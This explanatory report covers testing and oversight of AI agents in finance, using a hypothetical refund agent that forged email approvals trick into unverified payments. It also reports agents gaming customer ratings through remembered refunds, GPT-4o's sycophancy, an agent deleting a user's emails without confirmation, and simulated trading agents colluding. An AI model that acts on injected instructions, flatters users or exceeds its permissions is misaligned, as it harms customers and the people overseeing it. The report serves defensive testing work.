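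Suspending an agent is practical only if people can take over its work. *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expects financial firms to keep fallback options for their AI systems. If staff need five minutes for each refund request, handling all 40,000 would take more than 3,300 hours a month, the work of about 21 full-time employees. A company without enough staff will be tempted to leave a faulty agent running.

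A temporary limit can return the agent to service sooner. The table compares three such limits using the operational profile from the previous section. In that profile, 9% of requests come from an address that does not match the order. The comparison assumes that 30% of requests of every kind are for more than $50 and up to $200, and that forged approvals work as often for $50 as for $180.

| Temporary limit | Extra requests for staff per month | Expected loss from 500 forged emails |
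|---|---|---|
| $50 cap on every refund | 12,000 | $7,000 |
| $50 cap if the address does not match | 1,080 | $7,000 |
| Staff decide every request from an address that does not match | Up to 3,600 | $0 |

The company chooses the last option, which takes staff up to 300 hours a month. This narrows the agent's validated use from paying any customer whose identity it has verified to paying only customers who log in or write from the address on the order. Testers need to confirm that a thief can't get round the restriction by forging the sender's address.

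If the forged note had also worked from matching addresses, this limit would not have helped, and the company might have had to lower the cap for everyone. The FSB consultation lists similar responses to poor results, such as closer human oversight and limiting a system to lower-risk work. It describes many of them as temporary, until the firm fixes the underlying problem.

### Locating the cause

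The testers now change one part of the system at a time and send the original email 50 more times after each change.

| Part | Change | Unverified payments in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 14 |
| Model | Use a newer model | 6 |
| Prompt | Delete an instruction not to repeat checks that staff have done | 2 |
| Tool | Have the payment tool look up the identity check itself | 0 |
| Permission | Let the agent send gift-card codes only to the address on the order | 0 |

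The fall from 14 to 6 with the newer model could be chance, but the fall to 2 with the shorter prompt almost certainly isn't. With the tool change, the agent still tried to pay in 13 runs, but the tool blocked it each time.

Rerunning the email can't reveal a fault in the company's policy. To find one, someone has to ask the refund desk staff, who explain that they sometimes approve refunds by email. An engineer added the instruction to the prompt because of this, and the forged note imitated a real practice.

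The model, prompt, tool, permission and policy all contributed to the failure, so the company can choose a repair by what else it would prevent. The shorter prompt helps with this kind of story. The permission change keeps gift-card codes away from strangers, but an unverified sender could still trigger a refund. A newer model might misread fewer notes, but it could change how the agent handles every other request. The tool change protects against any false claim about identity, however the thief words it.

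The tool change would also have blocked the 58 refunds that staff really had approved, about 19 a month, so the company now requires staff to record approvals in the refund system, where the payment tool can look them up. An engineer also deletes the instruction from the prompt, so that the agent asks for an identity check instead of attempting a payment that the tool will block.

### Retesting and recording what remains

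The retest has to cover the whole combination, because the changes might interact. It has four parts:

- **The original email, 50 times.** The agent never pays, and tries to once.
- **200 new forged approvals that the engineers have not seen.** The agent tries to pay in 11 cases, and the tool blocks all of them.
- **100 requests with genuine approvals in the refund system.** The agent pays all 100.
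- **300 ordinary requests.** The agent makes five errors.

Testers also send the payment tool direct requests that falsely claim verification, and it rejects them. Because the attempts are blocked, the agent qualifies for conditional approval under the decision table. The company can lift its temporary limit and let the agent resume handling requests from addresses that don't match.

The 11 attempts show that the agent still mistakes some forged approvals for real ones, so any other tool that relies on the agent's judgment is exposed. If the company later gave the agent a tool to change delivery addresses, a thief could use the same forged note to redirect a parcel. This weakness should be recorded because the people who add the tool may otherwise never learn of it.

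The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company suggests that such a record should list the configuration, the scope of testing, open findings, conditions, the responsible owner and the events that require another assessment. For the refund agent, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Current model version, prompt 42, payment tool with identity lookup |
| Approved use | Refunds up to $200 to customers with a recorded identity check or staff approval |
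| Tests | Original email, 200 forged approvals, 100 genuine ones, 300 ordinary requests |
| Open finding | The agent tried to pay in 11 of 200 cases with forged approvals |
| Condition | No new tool may rely on the agent's own statement about identity |
| Monitoring | Staff review a daily sample of payments, and blocked attempts trigger an alert |
| Owner | Head of customer service |
| Next assessment | After any listed change, or in three months |

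The same company also proposes a common way to classify incidents and near misses, including by the source of the failure, how the firm detected it, and which control limited the loss. Under this scheme, the $180 test payment is a near miss that testers found, and the three earlier thefts are incidents that went unnoticed for up to three months.

### Regression sets and held-out sets

The company adds the coffee-machine email to its regression set, the past failures it reruns after every change. Without this case, an engineer who put the old instruction back in the prompt next year might not learn that it had caused thefts. Each stored case needs a record of how often the agent originally failed, because that rate determines how many runs the case needs. Ten runs are enough for the coffee-machine email, but a failure that occurred 2% of the time needs 149, so fixing the tool and testing it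 directly is often less work.

A regression set contains only cases that once caused trouble, so its results don't estimate how often the agent fails in real use. Engineers also know every case in it, so a pass may reflect only tuning to those cases.

Suppose that, before changing the tool, an engineer had tried a simpler repair and told the agent to ignore quoted approvals from the refunds team. Testers then tried this repair on two sets of 50 forged approvals, one that the engineer had studied and one that the testers had withheld.

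| Set | Payments before the repair | Payments after |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the engineer | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Held out | 15 of 50 | 11 of 50 |

In the held-out emails, the forged approvals come from a store manager, the customer's bank or a delivery company. The new instruction doesn't mention any of them. If the testers had looked only at the known emails, they would have concluded that the repair worked.

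A held-out set is useful only if it differs enough from the known cases. If a language model writes 100 forged approvals from one template and testers split them at random, the two halves will be nearly identical, and a repair tuned to one half will pass the other. Testers should hold out whole kinds of attack, such as every note that claims to come from a bank or every approval inside an attachment.

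Held-out sets also wear out with use. Suppose engineers try ten prompts that do nothing, and the agent's true failure rate on forged approvals stays at 20%. With 50 held-out emails, each prompt has about a 5% chance of producing five failures or fewer, which would look like at least a halving. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is:

1 − 0.952^10 = 39%

An engineer who kept the best of the ten could easily mistake a lucky result for a real fix. Testers can limit how often engineers learn the results and reserve a final set of cases for use only before a release. Once engineers have seen a held-out case, testers move it to the regression set and write a replacement.

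AI developers repeatedly attack and repair their models on a much larger scale, and GPT-5.6's results on Gray Swan's benchmark suggested that these repairs may not work against new attacks either.

The FSB consultation covers both regression sets and held-out sets, although it doesn't use these terms. Its steps for ongoing monitoring include repeating the pre-deployment tests, as with a regression set, and testing with new data or data that developers did not use in training, as with a held-out set.

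### Changes that reopen the assessment

The FSB consultation asks firms to adjust their testing after recent changes to an AI system, its data or real-world conditions. In its response, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company asked the FSB to define a material change and supplied a much fuller list of changes. The table summarises that list and gives an example of each kind of change for the refund agent.

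| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The model, its provider, fine-tuning or safety settings | The provider replaces the model version |
| Prompts, policies, information sources or safeguards | The refund period goes from 30 to 60 days |
| Data sources, their sensitivity or the mix of real inputs | Gift-card requests rise from 1% to 10% |
| Tools, connected systems or outside communications | The agent gains a tool for changing delivery addresses |
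| Credentials, permissions, spending authority or approval thresholds | The payment limit rises to $500 |
| Memory, autonomy or work with other agents | The agent starts remembering earlier conversations |
| Monitoring, logging, recovery or human oversight | Staff stop reviewing the daily sample |
| Hosting, supply chain or a critical supplier | The company switches payment provider |
| Scale, location, customers or intended use | The shop opens in France |
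| Threats, incidents, performance or newly discovered abilities | Thieves at another retailer start forging approvals |

The company behind the list sells certification for agents, so it benefits when its customers reassess them often. But the refund example supports many of the entries. The agent still accepts some forged notes, and a new tool could turn that weakness into a loss even if the model and prompt stayed the same. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB's final report, which followed in October, also warns that agents can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or prompts.

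A full assessment after each of these changes would take up nearly all of the refund company's time. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company generally prefers a targeted reassessment where the firm can show which parts of the system a change does not affect. Raising the payment limit to $500 would call for new tests of that limit, attacks that ask for $201 to $500, and a check on the staff who approve larger refunds. Repeating the tests of customers' dialects would add little. A new model could affect every part of the system, so it justifies a full assessment.

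People are bad at predicting which behaviours a prompt edit will leave unchanged. Running the regression set and a small random sample of ordinary requests takes little effort and checks their predictions. After 20 minor edits, each with its own targeted test, the agent may still be very different from the one that validators approved. This is a good reason to repeat the full assessment from time to time, even if no single change seems to require it.

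A company also has to find out about changes its suppliers make. The FSB consultation describes large banks that include notification clauses in their contracts and read suppliers' release notes to spot new AI features the bank has not approved.

### What regulators ask for

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents after feedback on the draft. The FSB now considers more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses, and wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask a person for approval. The refund agent's $200 limit is one such trigger, and an address that does not match the order could be another.

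The FSB dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and instead says firms should recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This matters for test design because a note that no experienced clerk would believe can still fool an agent. InfoCom's Greek-language *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) reports that the final version still asks for testing and continuous monitoring in proportion to the importance and risk of each use. The June draft described the practices as a menu for firms to choose from rather than an international standard.

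The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) counts 20 short case studies in it and notes that they cover AI from suppliers as well as a firm's own systems. The guidance creates no new regulatory expectations, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

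The examples of poor practice are the most useful part for testers. The National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI. Others set up governance only after deployment, so staff had no clear way to raise problems. At the refund company, a tester who found the $180 payment would not have known who could suspend the agent. The Paypers adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed.

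In a speech on the same day, an FCA official said that agents require "continuous, conditional assurance", and that firms' incident reporting must cover near misses as well as significant failures. Conditional approval of the refund agent is one way to provide this assurance, because the approval lapses when its conditions no longer hold. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents for financial services.

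The Australian Government goes further with its own agencies. An addendum to its technical standard for AI requires them to test agents against unexpected inputs, to make sure that agents stay within their constraints and access controls, and to review and revalidate them periodically. Agencies must also evaluate how an agent interacts with three other parts of the system:

- **Tools.** Does the agent choose the right tool and give it accurate values? Does the tool recover from faults?
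- **Environment.** Could connected systems or data sources have a bad influence on the agent, and do its boundaries hold?
- **Memory.** Does the agent store, update and retrieve information correctly?

Under the Australian criteria, testers would have to examine the payment tool, where the refund company made its most important repair, as well as the model. But the criteria set no pass marks or minimum number of tests, so an agency could meet them with very little evidence. They also include letting agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning. This may catch careless mistakes, but an agent that accepted a forged approval the first time could easily accept it again.

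### Insiders or outsiders

The FSB's consultation recommends that firms make staff who did not help design or develop an AI system responsible for monitoring it after deployment. People disagree about how much further this separation should go.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), a lobby group for large financial firms, argued that business teams should be able to test and monitor lower-risk uses themselves. By default, many banks also involve a "second line", a risk department that reviews the business teams' work. GFMA wants firms to spend less effort on an internal productivity tool than on a system that affects customers. It also asked the FSB not to let its examples become detailed requirements, including for testing.

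The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wants more layers of review for important or high-risk systems. The team that runs the agent would test it, a separate department would challenge the test plan and thresholds, and internal auditors would assess whether the controls are well designed and effective. Outside assessors would join in cases such as when the firm lacks independent experts, or when the agent has substantial autonomy or affects customers. EthicAI, a British company that assesses other organisations' AI, argues that an independent assessor has a perspective that suppliers and financial firms lack.

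Both sides have a financial interest, since GFMA's members would pay for the extra reviews and the two assessment companies sell them, but their arguments still deserve attention. Insiders know the refund policy, have access to the logs and can test a change the same afternoon. An outsider might not have known that staff really did approve refunds by email, which explained much of the $180 failure. But the insider who added the faulty instruction to the prompt has reason to call the failure a fluke, and outsiders may have seen the same trick at another company.

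Both sides accept lighter checks for low-risk systems, so it matters a lot who decides which systems are low-risk. If the refund team can classify its own agent, it may choose the category with the fewest checks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company would have the second line challenge this classification as well as the tests. That seems sensible even for firms that otherwise follow GFMA's approach, because reviewing a classification takes much less work than repeating a test.

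The refund company could divide the work without hiring an outsider for every round. Its engineers would repair the agent and run the regression set. Someone who does not report to the engineers' manager would keep the held-out set, choose the thresholds and decide the agent's status. An outside team would attack the agent every quarter, and its new attacks would replace held-out cases that the engineers had already seen.

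### How many organisations do this

Surveys of the financial sector provide more information about how many firms use AI than about how many test it. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey in which 52% of respondents from the sector reported actively adopting agents, including 29% who were still piloting them. The Paypers cites a joint survey by the FCA and the Bank of England in which 86% of firms used AI of some kind. Neither figure shows how many firms run challenge tests, keep held-out cases or retest after a change.

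The FCA's findings are about testing itself, but they refer to "some firms" without giving a number. They also come partly from programmes such as the FCA's AI Lab. Firms that choose to work with a regulator on AI are probably more careful than average, so weak testing may be more common elsewhere.

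## Which failures each method catches

The table compares three methods on nine possible failures of the refund agent, to help a company with a limited testing budget choose the tests likely to find the failures it worries about. Backtesting here includes replaying past requests to a new version of the agent. The ratings are judgements based on where each method gets its inputs, not measured detection rates.

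| Failure | Backtesting | Synthetic tests | Adversarial tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small error in common cases, such as leaving out a delivery charge | Likely: the records contain thousands of ordinary requests | Possible: testers know the right amount but write few ordinary cases | Unlikely: attackers look for larger sums |
| Shift in the mix of customers, such as more gift cards | Possible but late: old records reflect the old mix | Possible: testers can try a new mix in advance if they foresee it | Unlikely: attacks don't follow the mix of ordinary requests |
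| Rare combination, such as a gift-card refund while the order lookup times out | Unlikely: a month of records may not contain it | Likely if testers list both circumstances | Possible: a search may find it if it leads to a payment |
| New tool, such as one that changes delivery addresses | Unlikely: no past request used it | Likely: testers can write cases before release | Likely for misuse, but not for honest mistakes |
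| Hidden instructions in an email | Possible: the records contain only attacks that have already arrived | Possible: testers include only attacks they know | Likely if the attackers adapt to the agent |
| Unannounced model change | Likely for large effects, if testers replay requests after the change | Likely for large effects, if testers rerun cases after the change | Possible: old attacks reveal only changes in resistance |
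| Errors that build up in memory | Possible if the replay rebuilds the memory week by week | Likely if testers repeat the same cases as the memory grows | Possible: attackers can plant false memories, but ordinary ones cause errors too |
| Harmful interaction with other agents | Unlikely: a recorded agent can't react | Possible: testers can run several agents together if they have access to them | Possible: testers can imitate a hostile agent, but well-meaning ones also cause harm |
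| Policy that is itself wrong | Possible: later complaints may reveal it | Unlikely: testers take the right answer from the policy | Possible for loopholes, but not for rules that wrong honest customers |

### Where the methods disagree

Suppose the agent leaves out a $5 delivery charge in 1% of simple returns. This would affect 240 customers a month, and a replay of 4,000 random requests would include about 24 of the errors. None of the 11 synthetic cases described earlier would reveal the problem, because none is a plain return by a logged-in customer who paid by card. But if the old version made the same error, replay would show no difference between the two versions, and testers would notice only if they checked the amounts against the orders.

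Now suppose the agent pays twice when the order lookup times out during a gift-card refund. If one lookup in 500 times out, the double payment happens less than once a month, and the same replay has an 8% chance of including one. A tester who thinks of the combination can set it up in minutes.

Synthetic and adversarial tests find different faults in a new tool. A synthetic test in which a customer has moved house shows whether the agent changes the right address, while an adversarial test shows whether a stranger can redirect a parcel.

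A familiar tool can also become dangerous in a new setting. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents 25 pairs of similar tasks, where an agent could build a tool during a harmless first task and reuse it in a second task where security mattered. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of second tasks, although the researchers designed each pair around a known type of vulnerability. In a separate example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can also identify patients. Tests of a new tool should include jobs other than the one the company added it for.

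Replay and synthetic tests could both reveal an unannounced model change, but only if someone runs them after the change. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose supplier upgrades a model. The fund's returns change, but no alert goes off because every component still works as designed.

The methods differ most in whether they catch a wrong policy. If the policy limits refunds to the buyer, an agent that turns away someone returning a wedding present passes the synthetic test. An attacker would not notice the problem either. In a backtest, complaints from refused customers might reveal it.

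In July 2026, the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap emailed a customer a new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls when it meant 48, according to CX Foundation (2026), which covers customer service. The company's AI agent then confirmed the mistake, and the company shut the agent down after a news site reported it. A test that took the company's own emails as correct would have passed this agent. Fortune reports that Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist, and a tribunal later held the airline liable. A synthetic test could have caught that error, because the airline knew its real policy.

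### Errors that build up in memory

Many tests start the agent with an empty memory, so they miss any fault that comes from what it has stored. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent that remembered past conversations and the ratings customers gave it. They tested it on ten requests after every ten conversations. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a test at launch would have missed the problem. In the previous ten rounds, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings.

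That simulation was small and used an older model. In a broader experiment, the researchers gave seven leading models of the time misleading memories written for 40 cases. Models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro put past ratings ahead of the customer's or the company's interests in more than 60% of cases. No model did so without the memories. Telling the models to treat memories only as references reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

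Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, designed a test that separates the effect of memory from other changes:

1. **Build the memory.** The agent works through a number of past interactions, written ℓ, and stores what it normally would.
2. **Freeze it.** The testers make a read-only copy, so that the test requests don't add to it.
3. **Run the probes.** The agent handles a fixed set of test requests with this memory.
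4. **Remove the memory.** The same agent handles the same requests with nothing stored.
5. **Compare.** A failure counts as memory-induced if the agent fails with the memory, passes without it, and takes the faulty content from it.
6. **Repeat.** The testers increase ℓ and start again.

The result is a curve that shows how the risk changes as the memory grows:

q(ℓ) = memory-induced failures after ℓ interactions / number of probes

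The researchers tried this on simulated office assistants at a medical practice and a university, each with about 4,000 interactions. They ran 40 probes after every 200 interactions. With memory systems that searched widely through old records, q rose to between 30% and 50%. With a system that favoured recent records, q mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers warn that these rates depend on the chosen probes and don't estimate how often such failures occur in real use.

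Some errors came from summaries. One email promised an employee £15,000 in severance pay and another promised a colleague £25,000. The memory system combined them into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how repeated summarising can make stored facts less and less accurate, and suggests measuring how much the memory differs from a reliable record. The refund company could use its payment ledger as that record and check what the agent remembers about a sample of customers.

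Running the probes without memory is necessary because failures can increase for reasons unrelated to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues also ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from a mailbox at the energy company Enron as it neared collapse in 2001. Violations increased with and without memory because the emails were becoming more sensitive. Similarly, the refund agent might make more errors in January because of gift cards rather than its memory.

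The contents of an agent's memory matter more than whether it has one. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents used their tools worse in 5% to 12% of cases with neutral memories, and in 38% to 83% with biased ones. In a further experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, agents exposed passwords and other credentials more often as harmless memories accumulated. The software around the model mattered too, as GPT-5.4's rate peaked at 10% on one agent platform and 30% on another.

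The refund company could run the same 200 emails every month, once with a copy of the agent's current memory and once with an empty one. If the agent failed 22 with the memory and 5 without it, the memory would almost certainly be causing the extra failures.

### Agents that affect each other

Two agents can each pass their own tests and still do harm together. Suppose the refund company adds a warehouse agent that marks an item as returned when the refund agent opens a claim, because an open claim usually means that a parcel is on its way. The refund agent pays when the item is marked as returned, so the company refunds kettles that never came back.

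Nagaraj and Lee study such effects mathematically. In their model, harm grows as agents defer more to one another, and one compromised agent can persuade others to misbehave. A simple case shows why separate tests underestimate the risk. In a long chain of agents, each makes its own mistakes at a rate b and adopts the previous agent's mistake with probability d. When b is small, the error rate approaches:

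x = b / (1 − d)

If each agent on its own makes mistakes in 1% of cases, the chain's error rate approaches 2% when agents adopt half of the mistakes they receive, and about 5% when they adopt 80%. Testing each agent alone measures only the 1% rate.

Agents built on the same model can also fail together. If the refund company used the same model for its refund agent and for a second agent that checks for fraud, a forged note that fooled one might fool the other.

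Shao and colleagues measured a related effect in a coding system. An automated process improved the system's performance by having a model produce three answers and then combine them. The change looked harmless, but the system's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most dangerous.

Agents can cooperate in harmful ways without being instructed to. Aldridge and Krawciw cite simulations in which trading agents learned to keep their profits at cartel levels without any agreement or communication. Most of this evidence comes from theory and simulation, so it shows that such failures are possible but not how common they are.

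### What only real use reveals

Even a company that used all three methods well would miss some failures until they affected customers:

- **A policy that wrongs honest customers.** The tests treat the policy as correct, so someone outside them has to object.
- **Trouble with someone else's agent.** The company can't run every shopping assistant that might write to it.
- **A shift in customers that nobody foresaw.** The new requests don't exist in past records or in the testers' imagination.
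- **A model change between rounds of tests.** Customers deal with the new model before the testers do.

Complaints are often the quickest way to discover a bad policy. Klarna, a payments company, reversed its plan to replace all its human service agents after customers complained about its chatbot, according to Fortune. But customers will complain about a missing $60 and probably not about an extra $60, so a company also needs to monitor its payment ledger.

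Companies can monitor conversations as they happen. The Tuck School of Business's *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes one such system at Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform. People and an algorithm watched the AI's chats with customers, and a person took over when the algorithm flagged a high risk of failure. This can stop a bad conversation, but it may miss an agent that politely applies a bad policy.

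Monitoring can also cover memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved from memory before it replies. The monitor caught 97% of memory-induced violations in the medical scenario and 98% in the university one. Judging from its other published scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

The comparison table can be checked against real faults described in three published post-mortems. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions.

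Before release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and began the release on 24 April. Early use and user feedback made the sycophancy clear within days, and OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

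OpenAI thinks several changes that each looked beneficial may together have caused GPT-4o's sycophancy. One change was training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's earlier admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This case involved a chatbot, so it provides little evidence of how sycophancy affects payments. The lesson about ratings still applies to agents. If the refund company chose between two prompts by customer satisfaction, it might well pick the one that makes the agent pay too readily. The combined changes are a real example of why the refund company retested its repairs together.

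### Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third, in software that prepares the model for Google's chips, sometimes discarded the most likely next word.

Anthropic normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures, spot checks and initial releases to small groups. None of these revealed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

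The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model, so a round of 150 tests would have included only about one affected request. After an unrelated change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour.

An agent inherits faults like these from its model, and they may do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot. If a refund takes ten requests to the model and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, 7.7% of refunds will include at least one misrouted request. Anthropic's system tended to keep sending follow-up requests to the same wrong server, so the fault would have affected fewer refunds but each one more severely. An agent also can't reverse a mistaken payment just by correcting itself in its next message.

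The faults also affected some ways of accessing the model far more than others. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's. A company that tested its agent through one service and ran it through another could have missed the problem.

### Claude Code, March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that worsened Claude Code, a deployed agent that writes and edits software.

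On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning to make it faster. In Anthropic's tests, less reasoning had slightly lowered intelligence and greatly shortened delays on most tasks. Users disliked the tradeoff, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

On 26 March, Anthropic engineers made a change to clear old reasoning from any session idle for more than an hour. A bug made the system clear it again on every later turn, so the agent kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The change passed human and automated reviews, unit and end-to-end tests, and use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the bug harder to reproduce.

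On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep replies short. Several weeks of tests had shown no loss of quality. After users complained, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, and they deleted the instruction on 20 April. Testers need about 2,900 independent runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a drop of that size, such as a fall in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77%.

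The table gives the time from the start of each release until the company began to withdraw or fix it. The last column is a judgement made in hindsight, when designing a suitable test is much easier.

| Fault | Time in use | Test that could have found it, in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 4 days | Synthetic: ask for the same advice while expressing different opinions, and check that the advice stays the same |
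| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days | Synthetic: run fixed cases continuously on the live service |
| Wrong characters in Claude's replies | 8 days | Replay: scan replies from each type of hardware for unexpected characters |
| Likely words discarded | About 10 days on Haiku 3.5 | Replay: run the same prompts on each type of hardware, under realistic load |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | 34 days | None: tests had measured the loss, but users had to say whether it was worthwhile |
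| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | Synthetic: leave a session idle for over an hour, then resume it |
| Claude Code's shorter replies | 4 days | Synthetic: use a wider range of coding tasks, and remove each line of the prompt in turn |

These faults mostly fit the comparison table. The idle-session bug needed a combination of circumstances that nobody had tested. The reduced reasoning resembles a wrong policy, because the tests measured its effects and the company still made the wrong choice. Anthropic's experience in 2025 shows why the table's rating for model changes covers only large effects. Adversarial tests would probably have missed all seven faults, since none needed an attacker, but most successful attacks would not appear in post-mortems about product quality.

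Another test missed a failure because it was too small. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports that Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, tried an OpenClaw agent on a dummy inbox before giving it her real one in February 2026. Her real inbox was so large that the agent lost her instruction to confirm before acting and began deleting emails, and she had to switch off her computer to stop it. A synthetic test with a full-sized copy of the inbox could have revealed this problem.

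### Why published failures mislead

A post-mortem describes a fault that tests missed, so a collection of post-mortems cannot show how many faults tests caught. Suppose one company's tests catch 95 of 100 faults and another's catch 5 of 10, so both miss five. If each company publishes post-mortems on three of the faults it missed, their public records look the same, even though the first company's tests are far better.

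OpenAI reported in its post-mortem that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which allows a rough estimate of how often an update has a serious fault. If the April update was the only one that did, the rate is one in five. But a sample of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 72%, and it leaves out faulty updates that OpenAI stopped before release.

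Companies' choices about which faults to publicize add a second bias. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it doesn't usually share so much technical detail, but that the scope and complexity of the faults justified it. Companies have less reason to explain a fault that they found and fixed before customers noticed. Users' reports helped expose the problem in all three post-mortems, so this sample probably exaggerates how often complaints find faults that tests and monitoring miss.

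Accounts of the same incident can also differ. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* describes several severe failures of Amazon's shopping website in one week of March 2026. Internal documents mentioned a "trend of incidents" tied to changes engineers had made with generative AI. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that AI-written code had not caused it.

Hindsight can also make a test look better than it is. Anthropic had its code-review tool re-examine the changes behind the idle-session bug. With the necessary code available, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. But Anthropic already knew those changes were faulty, and it did not report how many warnings the tool would raise about harmless changes.

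The refund company can get better evidence about its tests by planting faults in a copy of the agent. Without telling the testers, engineers might remove the instruction to verify customers, leave out delivery charges or swap the model. If the tests caught 15 of 20 planted faults, the detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%.

Testers can only plant faults that someone has thought of. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional risk assessment, as used for nuclear plants, assumes that engineers can identify most failure modes in advance. That assumption is a poor fit for AI systems in open-ended settings, so a company's tests may catch a smaller share of real faults than of planted ones.
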